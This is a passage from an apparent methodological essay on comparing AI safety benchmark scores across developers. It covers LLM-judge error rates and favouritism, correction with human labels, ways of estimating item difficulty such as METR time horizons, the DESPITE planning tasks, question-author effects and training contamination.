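A pilot experiment gives a more direct test. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content, and translated each part separately. They then had two judges grade responses from Google's Gemini:

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | Qwen3.8 Flash as judge |
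|---|---|---|
| Share of responses judged unsafe | 6.4% | 17.4% |
| Increase from translating the harmful content | 11.5 points | 9.9 points |

(The increase can be larger than the overall share because it counts a request as unsafe if either of two responses to it was.)

Changing the judge from Haiku to Qwen nearly tripled the number of responses labeled unsafe but changed the estimated effect of translation by less than 2 points. Haiku labeled 152 responses unsafe. Qwen gave the same label to 147 of those and to 266 others. Qwen therefore seems to have had a lower threshold for labeling a response unsafe, and to have applied it fairly evenly whether or not the harmful content was in translation. The estimated effect is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 15.9 points under Qwen, so the pilot can't rule out a larger difference in the effect between judges.

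The pilot compared responses from the same model. Responses from two developers' models probably differ more in style, length and format, all of which can influence a judge, so the judge's errors are less likely to cancel out in that comparison.

Whether a judge's severity cancels out of a comparison between models also depends on the scale. Suppose two models pass 95% and 88% of items under one judge, a difference of one log-odds unit. Under a judge one unit stricter, they would pass 88% and 73%. The difference is still one log-odds unit, but it grows from 7 to 15 percentage points.

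### When a judge's errors cancel

For pass-or-fail verdicts, let e be the share of unsafe responses that the judge wrongly passes and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly fails. Then:

measured pass rate = true pass rate × (1 − f) + (1 − true pass rate) × e

If e and f are the same for both developers, subtracting one developer's measured rate from the other's gives:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − e − f)

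The errors therefore shrink the difference but can't reverse it, provided that e and f add up to less than 1.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured both error rates for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku checked short science answers, constructed so that the correct verdicts were known, against lists of required points. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of the points that were present. With the same error rates on a safety test, true pass rates of 90% and 80% would appear as about 91% and 82%, shrinking the difference from 10 points to about 9.

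The errors can be much larger. In the Norwegian tests, the smallest judge gave a rating of minor or pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated as severe failures. If GPT-5 was right and the smallest judge never rated a minor failure or a pass as severe, a 10-point difference in severe failures would appear as less than 6 points.

The errors no longer cancel if the judge's error rates differ between developers. Suppose developer A's true pass rate is 80% and B's is 85%. A judge that never fails a safe response passes half of A's unsafe responses but only a tenth of B's. A will appear to pass 90% of the time and B 86.5%, so the less safe developer gets the higher score.

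Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which language models gave their own responses higher scores. Zhou and colleagues avoided the most obvious risk by choosing judges from companies whose models they weren't testing. In Zhang's main experiment, Sonnet graded its own responses and those of five competitors.

Using one judge from each developer reveals favoritism but doesn't show which judge is biased. Averaging the two judges' results gives the true gap between the developers' models only if both judges favor their own developer equally. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models had the same limitations. A judge from a third company would help if it favored neither developer, but checking that requires human grades.

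### Agreement is not accuracy

Judges that agree may be making the same mistakes. In the multilingual pilot, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as a third judge on some of the Gemini responses. GPT-4o and Haiku disagreed on whether 53 of these responses were unsafe, and Qwen gave the same verdict as GPT-4o on 42 of them. By majority vote, Haiku would therefore have seemed too lenient.

After the main experiment, two people graded 185 of its responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. Haiku had called six responses unsafe that were safe according to the human grades, and had missed one unsafe response. For Qwen, the figures were seven and one. Both judges were slightly too strict by this standard. The audit didn't include the pilot's responses, so it doesn't settle the earlier dispute, but it shows that two judges can err in the same direction.

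High agreement between judges can be nearly meaningless when unsafe responses are rare. Haiku and Qwen agreed on 99.2% of about 2,700 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. But Haiku labeled five responses unsafe and Qwen labeled 19, and they both labeled only one response unsafe. Almost all their agreement was on responses that neither judge labeled unsafe.

Some researchers instead report a reliability statistic from a single judge's verdicts, such as KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist distinguish good answers from bad ones. Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.522 from Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct verdicts, although Haiku was wrong about 4.7% of the time. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Data from only one judge and one prompt contain no variation that could separate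 the judge's errors from differences between the answers.

Asking the same judge again doesn't correct its bias. Sunkavalli found that most judges' scores were stable after averaging one or two gradings, but they remained too high or too low.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Human grades for a sample of responses can correct a judge's average without anyone having to grade the full set:

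1. Draw a random sample of responses from each developer.

2. Have people grade the sample without knowing which developer each response came from or what the judge decided.

3. For each developer, subtract the judge's pass rate on the sample from the human pass rate.

4. Add the result to the judge's pass rate on all of that developer's responses.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of A's 5,000 responses. In a sample of 400 of them, the judge passes 91% and human graders pass 85%. The correction is −6 points, so A's estimated pass rate is 84%. If the judge and the humans disagree on 10% of the sample, the correction has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Correcting B in the same way adds a similar error, so the correction to the difference between A and B has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Samples of this size would detect favoritism of 5 or 6 points but could easily miss favoritism of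 2 points.

Each developer needs its own sample, because a single correction would shift all developers' scores equally. That would correct the average score but leave any favoritism between developers in place.

Sunkavalli tested this kind of correction on essays that had not been used to calculate it. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Rescaling the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154. The remaining error came mainly from disagreements about individual essays, which no general adjustment can remove.

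The correction therefore helps averages much more than individual verdicts. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After a correction based on 100 human grades, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A developer comparison needs only accurate averages, but a filter that used the corrected judge to block individual responses would still make many mistakes.

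Evaluators also have to redo a correction when the judge changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay grade by 133 points, and correcting each version separately removed almost the whole difference. Evaluators can detect such changes by having each new version regrade a fixed set of responses. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, but the smallest change required about 100.

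Human labels can be wrong too. Sunkavalli's Brazilian grades came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their graders, so we don't know how severe those graders were. For some safety items, it is also hard to decide what should count as harmful. Someone would have to tell human graders whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is a violation before they could judge which of Zhang's prompts handled copyright correctly.

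## Measuring difficulty without the models' own results

The two scores in the opening example determine only a sum: A's lead over B plus the extra difficulty of task 2 equals one log-odds unit. A model that attempts both tasks can separate the two, but so can anything else that reveals how much harder task 2 is. Suppose difficulty depends on something an analyst can measure without running the models, such as how long a task takes a person:

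difficulty of item i = c + λ × x_i + e_i

Here x_i is the outside measure, λ is how much difficulty one unit of the measure adds, in log-odds units, c is a constant, and e_i is the part of difficulty the measure doesn't capture. If task 2 is one unit higher on the measure and λ is 0.4, task 2 is 0.4 units harder, so A's lead is 0.6 units. The analyst has compared A with B even though no model attempted both tasks.

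The comparison assumes that items with the same measured difficulty are equally hard on average, whichever test they come from and whichever developer's models attempt them. If each developer's models attempted several items, the analyst can test part of this assumption by checking whether A's and B's pass rates fall equally quickly as measured difficulty rises. This check cannot detect a constant shift. If every item in B's test is half a unit harder than measured, the results will look the same as if B's models were half a unit less safe.

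Any error in the measure therefore goes straight into the comparison:

estimated lead = true lead + true extra difficulty − measured extra difficulty

Suppose A and B are equally safe and task 2 is one unit harder, but it is measured as only 0.4 units harder. The estimated lead is then 0 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so A would appear to pass about 65% of the time on an item that B passes half the time. Errors that vary independently from item to item mostly average out. If their standard deviation is one unit, they add an error of about 0.32 units to the lead when each developer takes 20 items, and 0.1 units when each takes 200. An error that affects a whole test does not shrink as items are added.

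### Human completion time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that METR then fits a separate curve for each model, which amounts to:

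log-odds of success = k_m × (log H_m − log t_i)

Here t_i is the human time for task i, k_m is how steeply model m's success falls as tasks get longer, and H_m is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter formula with log time in place of the estimated difficulty and a slope for each model instead of each item. With logs to base 2, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.5 would succeed on 73% of half-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

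The scale is in minutes, so its zero point and unit are not arbitrary. An analyst could compare two developers' horizons even if their models had attempted different tasks, as long as the times were accurate and an hour of human work was equally hard for both developers' models.

Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that expanding the task suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and the rest rely on estimates. If those estimates were all twice the true times, the horizon of a model that fails about half the long tasks could come out nearly twice as long as it should be. A weaker model's horizon, which depends on short tasks, would hardly change, so the gap between the two models would look too large.

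Sampling error is also large at that end of the scale. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon, down from 4.4 times before the expansion. METR has considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time and thinks the results would probably stay within the existing intervals, but intervals that wide could still hide a substantial difference between developers. Human time also matches difficulty for AI only loosely. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, difficulty estimated from agents' results had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human time across 1,676 tasks.

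Even accurate human completion times may measure the wrong thing in safety tests. A person might need two minutes to write a threatening message and a week to plan a burglary, but a model can decline either request in one sentence. The longer task may look easier to pass, because a model that attempts it and fails can count as passing. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) separates propensity from capability and describes METR's work on measuring propensity as exploratory.

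### Predicting difficulty from the task

An analyst can also predict difficulty from a task's description, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* does to avoid the cost of running agents on every new task. The paper uses results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks of coding, math, web browsing and other skills. The method works like this:

1. Fit the Rasch model to the agents' results to estimate each task's difficulty. Rescale the difficulties within each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

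2. Have Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task's description and reason about it in writing, without running the task.

3. Have five small language models read the description and the reasoning, and record how uncertain they are about each next word. Add other features, such as the structure of the description.

4. Fit a regression that predicts difficulty from these features, and test it on tasks left out of the fit.

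The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with the estimated difficulties when the regression was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when it was trained only on other benchmarks. Using the length of the description alone gave a correlation of about 0.1 in both cases.

An earlier scoring method would have made such predictions look much better. It subtracts a task's predicted difficulty from an agent's estimated ability, then calculates how often this difference is higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. This share, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The difficulties estimated from the results themselves scored 0.937. Giving every task the same difficulty still scored 0.715, because more able agents succeed more often on almost all tasks. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty scored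 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark.

A high AUC is therefore poor evidence that a measure can link two developers' tests. The rank correlations are more informative, and they are low. Suppose two developers' tasks come from the same benchmark and differ by one unit in average difficulty. As a rough rule, a predictor recovers a share of this difference equal to its squared correlation with difficulty. A predictor with a correlation of 0.4 would recover 0.16 units, and the remaining 0.84 would look like an effect of the developers' choices.

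The rescaling in step 1 creates a further problem when the developers used different benchmarks. It removes every difference in average difficulty between benchmarks, so even a perfect predictor of the rescaled values couldn't show which benchmark was harder. The method is also only partly independent of the models' results. It needs no results for a new task, but it is fitted to agents' results on old tasks. If most of those agents share a weakness, the method will count that weakness as task difficulty.

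### Rating which tendencies a task calls for

A rater can avoid the response table by judging what each task requires. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this for propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They argue that the usual item response curve doesn't suit a propensity, because a model can fail by having too much of it or too little. In one example, a model must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, a model can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

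They therefore give each item a band of suitable propensities, from l to u, instead of a single difficulty:

chance of passing = K × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, a sets how sharply the chance falls at the edges, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. K makes the chance equal 1 in the middle of the band, and an adjustment to a for narrow bands keeps the chance near 50% at the edges. If u is so high that no model exceeds it, the formula becomes the two-parameter model. A band would suit an ambiguous medical question, which a model can fail by refusing or by giving dangerous advice. It would also put refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones on the same scale, whereas an ordinary safety score treats them as separate tests.

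GPT-4.1 rated the bands using a written guide that described each level from −3 to +3. With the bands fixed, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could estimate each model's propensity from its own answers, without a pool of other models. They then used system prompts to push 12 models toward seven levels of each propensity. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or higher. The ratings therefore seem to capture real changes within one model.

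The evidence that ratings carry over to other tests is weaker. The team used six existing benchmarks, such as law school admission questions, none of which is a safety test. It predicted each model's successes from ratings of 18 capabilities, then added propensity ratings. This raised the AUC by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the fit. The increase on benchmarks included in the fit was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

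All the models were also tested on the same items, so the experiments don't test comparisons between developers whose models were given different items. The rater's errors would matter a great deal there. For example, if GPT-4.1 placed the bands one level too high on every privacy item, a developer tested only on privacy would get a propensity one level too high.

### A separate panel of models

A panel of models can also measure difficulty if it is separate from the models being compared. In the earlier example, developer C's model, which attempted both tasks, had this role. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, used seven models in this way on DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one scenario, a robot has to put down a knife near a child. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal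 but puts the child at risk, while putting it in a drawer is safe but takes more actions. The model receives a description of the situation but is not told which actions are dangerous, and a program checks its plan.

The program scores each plan on feasibility (whether it works), safety (whether it works without causing danger), and safety intention (whether it avoids danger, regardless of whether it works). To score safety intention, the program supplies whatever conditions each action needs and checks whether the actions would cause harm. A task's difficulty on each score is the share of the seven panel models that fail it.

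Zhang and colleagues then compared these difficulties with two properties of the tasks that require no language model's results. Plan length is the number of actions in a reference plan, and safety effort is the number of extra actions that the safe reference plan needs compared with the unsafe one. The figures below are Cohen's d, the difference between the hardest and easiest tasks in standard deviations:

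| | Feasibility difficulty | Safety difficulty | Safety intention difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan length | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Safety effort | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Long plans are hard to get right but only slightly harder than short ones to keep free of danger. Safety effort shows the opposite pattern. This is the best evidence here that a measure of how much work a task takes, such as human time, can miss much of what makes it hard to do safely. Tasks with dangers such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service made up 18.4% of the tasks that were easiest to complete safely and 40.0% of the hardest, yet their plans were shorter on average than those for tasks with physical dangers (4.3 actions against 5.2). An analyst who adjusted for plan length would therefore treat them as slightly easier, and a developer tested mainly on them would look less safe than it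 is.

Safety effort is still too weakly related to difficulty to link two tests by itself. If it follows a bell curve at each level of difficulty, a d of 0.57 means a task from the hardest group requires more safety effort than one from the easiest group about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if effort and difficulty were unrelated. The comparison also leaves out the tasks in between, where the differences are presumably smaller.

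The right measure also depends on what counts as a pass. Across 23 models, the safety rate was close to the feasibility rate multiplied by the safety intention rate. When DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned before answering, its safety rate rose from 19.0% to 56.3%, mainly because its feasibility rate rose from 51.4% to 99.3%, while its safety intention rate rose only from 46.4% to 56.9%. Someone comparing safety rates across tasks would therefore have to adjust for difficulty in both feasibility and safety intention.

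The panel's difficulty estimates seem to carry over to some other developers. Three models from Moonshot AI and Mistral, which were not in the main experiments, did substantially worse on tasks that the panel had done poorly on. But the panel's seven models give only a coarse measure of difficulty. If each has an even chance of failing a task, the share that fail has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points from luck alone.

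The choice of panel can also favor a developer. If one of A's models is on the panel, tasks that exploit A's particular weaknesses will count as harder, and the adjustment will partly discount A's failures on them. Selecting only the hardest tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did for their main comparison of 23 models, can instead lower A's raw scores relative to other developers', because it favors tasks that the panel models failed.

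### Who wrote the question

An item's author can provide some information about its difficulty before any model attempts it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight language models write math questions for one another, one from each model in each of 44 areas. They split a question's difficulty into a part that all the author's questions share and a remainder:

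log-odds that model m answers question i = θ_m − (α_w + δ_i)

Here θ_m is the answering model's strength, α_w is the contribution of author w, and δ_i is the remainder for question i. If safety items worked the same way, an analyst could treat the remainders as random errors and compare developers tested on different items by the same author.

The data can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the author and how much from the remainder, so the split depends on the prior, as it does for a judge's severity and its interactions with items. With 44 questions per author and equal prior variances, about 98% of the average difficulty of an author's questions would be attributed to the author.

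An author model's contribution includes both the difficulty of its questions and its skill as a critic, because it also checked the answers to those questions for errors. Other models or people settled any dispute. Marro and colleagues considered giving the critic role a separate term but found that it wasn't identifiable. When an answer survives, the question may have been easy, which calls for a lower estimate of the author, or the critic may have missed a mistake, which calls for a lower estimate of the critic. A company that writes and grades its own safety test creates the same ambiguity.

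Models that were better at answering questions also tended to write harder ones (a rank correlation of 0.69, from only eight models). If companies' safety tests follow this pattern, a developer with strong models may face a harder test when it tests itself, and its raw score will understate its models' safety. But a company's model may also have an advantage on the company's own test, and the experiment can't show whether models have an advantage on questions they wrote. Each model had to answer its own questions, but those answers were used only to decide which questions to admit. The strength scores come from answers to questions written by other models.

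DESPITE raises the same question because DeepSeek-V3.1 generated its tasks. People reviewed the tasks that passed automatic checks and rejected about a third of them, but the remaining tasks may still be more natural for DeepSeek's own models. Testing for this would require similar tasks written by another company's model.

### Familiarity with a test

Training on test items makes them easier for one developer's models and leaves their difficulty unchanged for everyone else's:

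difficulty of item i for developer d = β_i − g_di

Here β_i is the item's ordinary difficulty and g_di is the developer's familiarity with it. If models trained on a list of harmful prompts also refuse new ones more reliably, their tendency to refuse has improved. Familiarity is only the part of the improvement that disappears on new items of the same kind.

An outside measure of difficulty usually doesn't reflect a model's familiarity with a task. A task takes a person an hour whether or not a developer has trained a model on it. If A's developer trained it on 60% of the items and this made each of those items two units easier for A, A would gain 1.2 units on average, and the analyst would attribute the whole gain to A's tendency.

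Predicted difficulty can still provide a baseline for observed difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* compares the two for a pair of coding tasks that an OpenAI audit had criticized. One task lacked information needed to solve it, and agents found it 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. The audit had cited the other as an example of contamination, meaning that models had seen it in training, and agents found it 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Two examples can't show how often such gaps reveal contamination. The results also combine all the agents, so they don't show which developers' models were familiar with the task. Finding that out would require calculating the gap separately for each developer.

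Running both developers' models on new items gives a clearer answer. Here is an invented example:

| | Public items | New items | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 88% | 62% | 1.5 |
| B's model | 73% | 62% | 0.5 |

If model B's developer never trained on the public items, B's drop means that the new items are half a unit harder. Model A drops one unit more than B because of its familiarity with the public items. The two models tie on the new items. If both developers had trained on the public items, the calculation would show only how much more A had gained from that training than B.

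A's score might also drop further because the new items happen to be a kind that A's model handles badly. An evaluator can make this less likely by matching the new items to the public ones on type of danger and safety effort.
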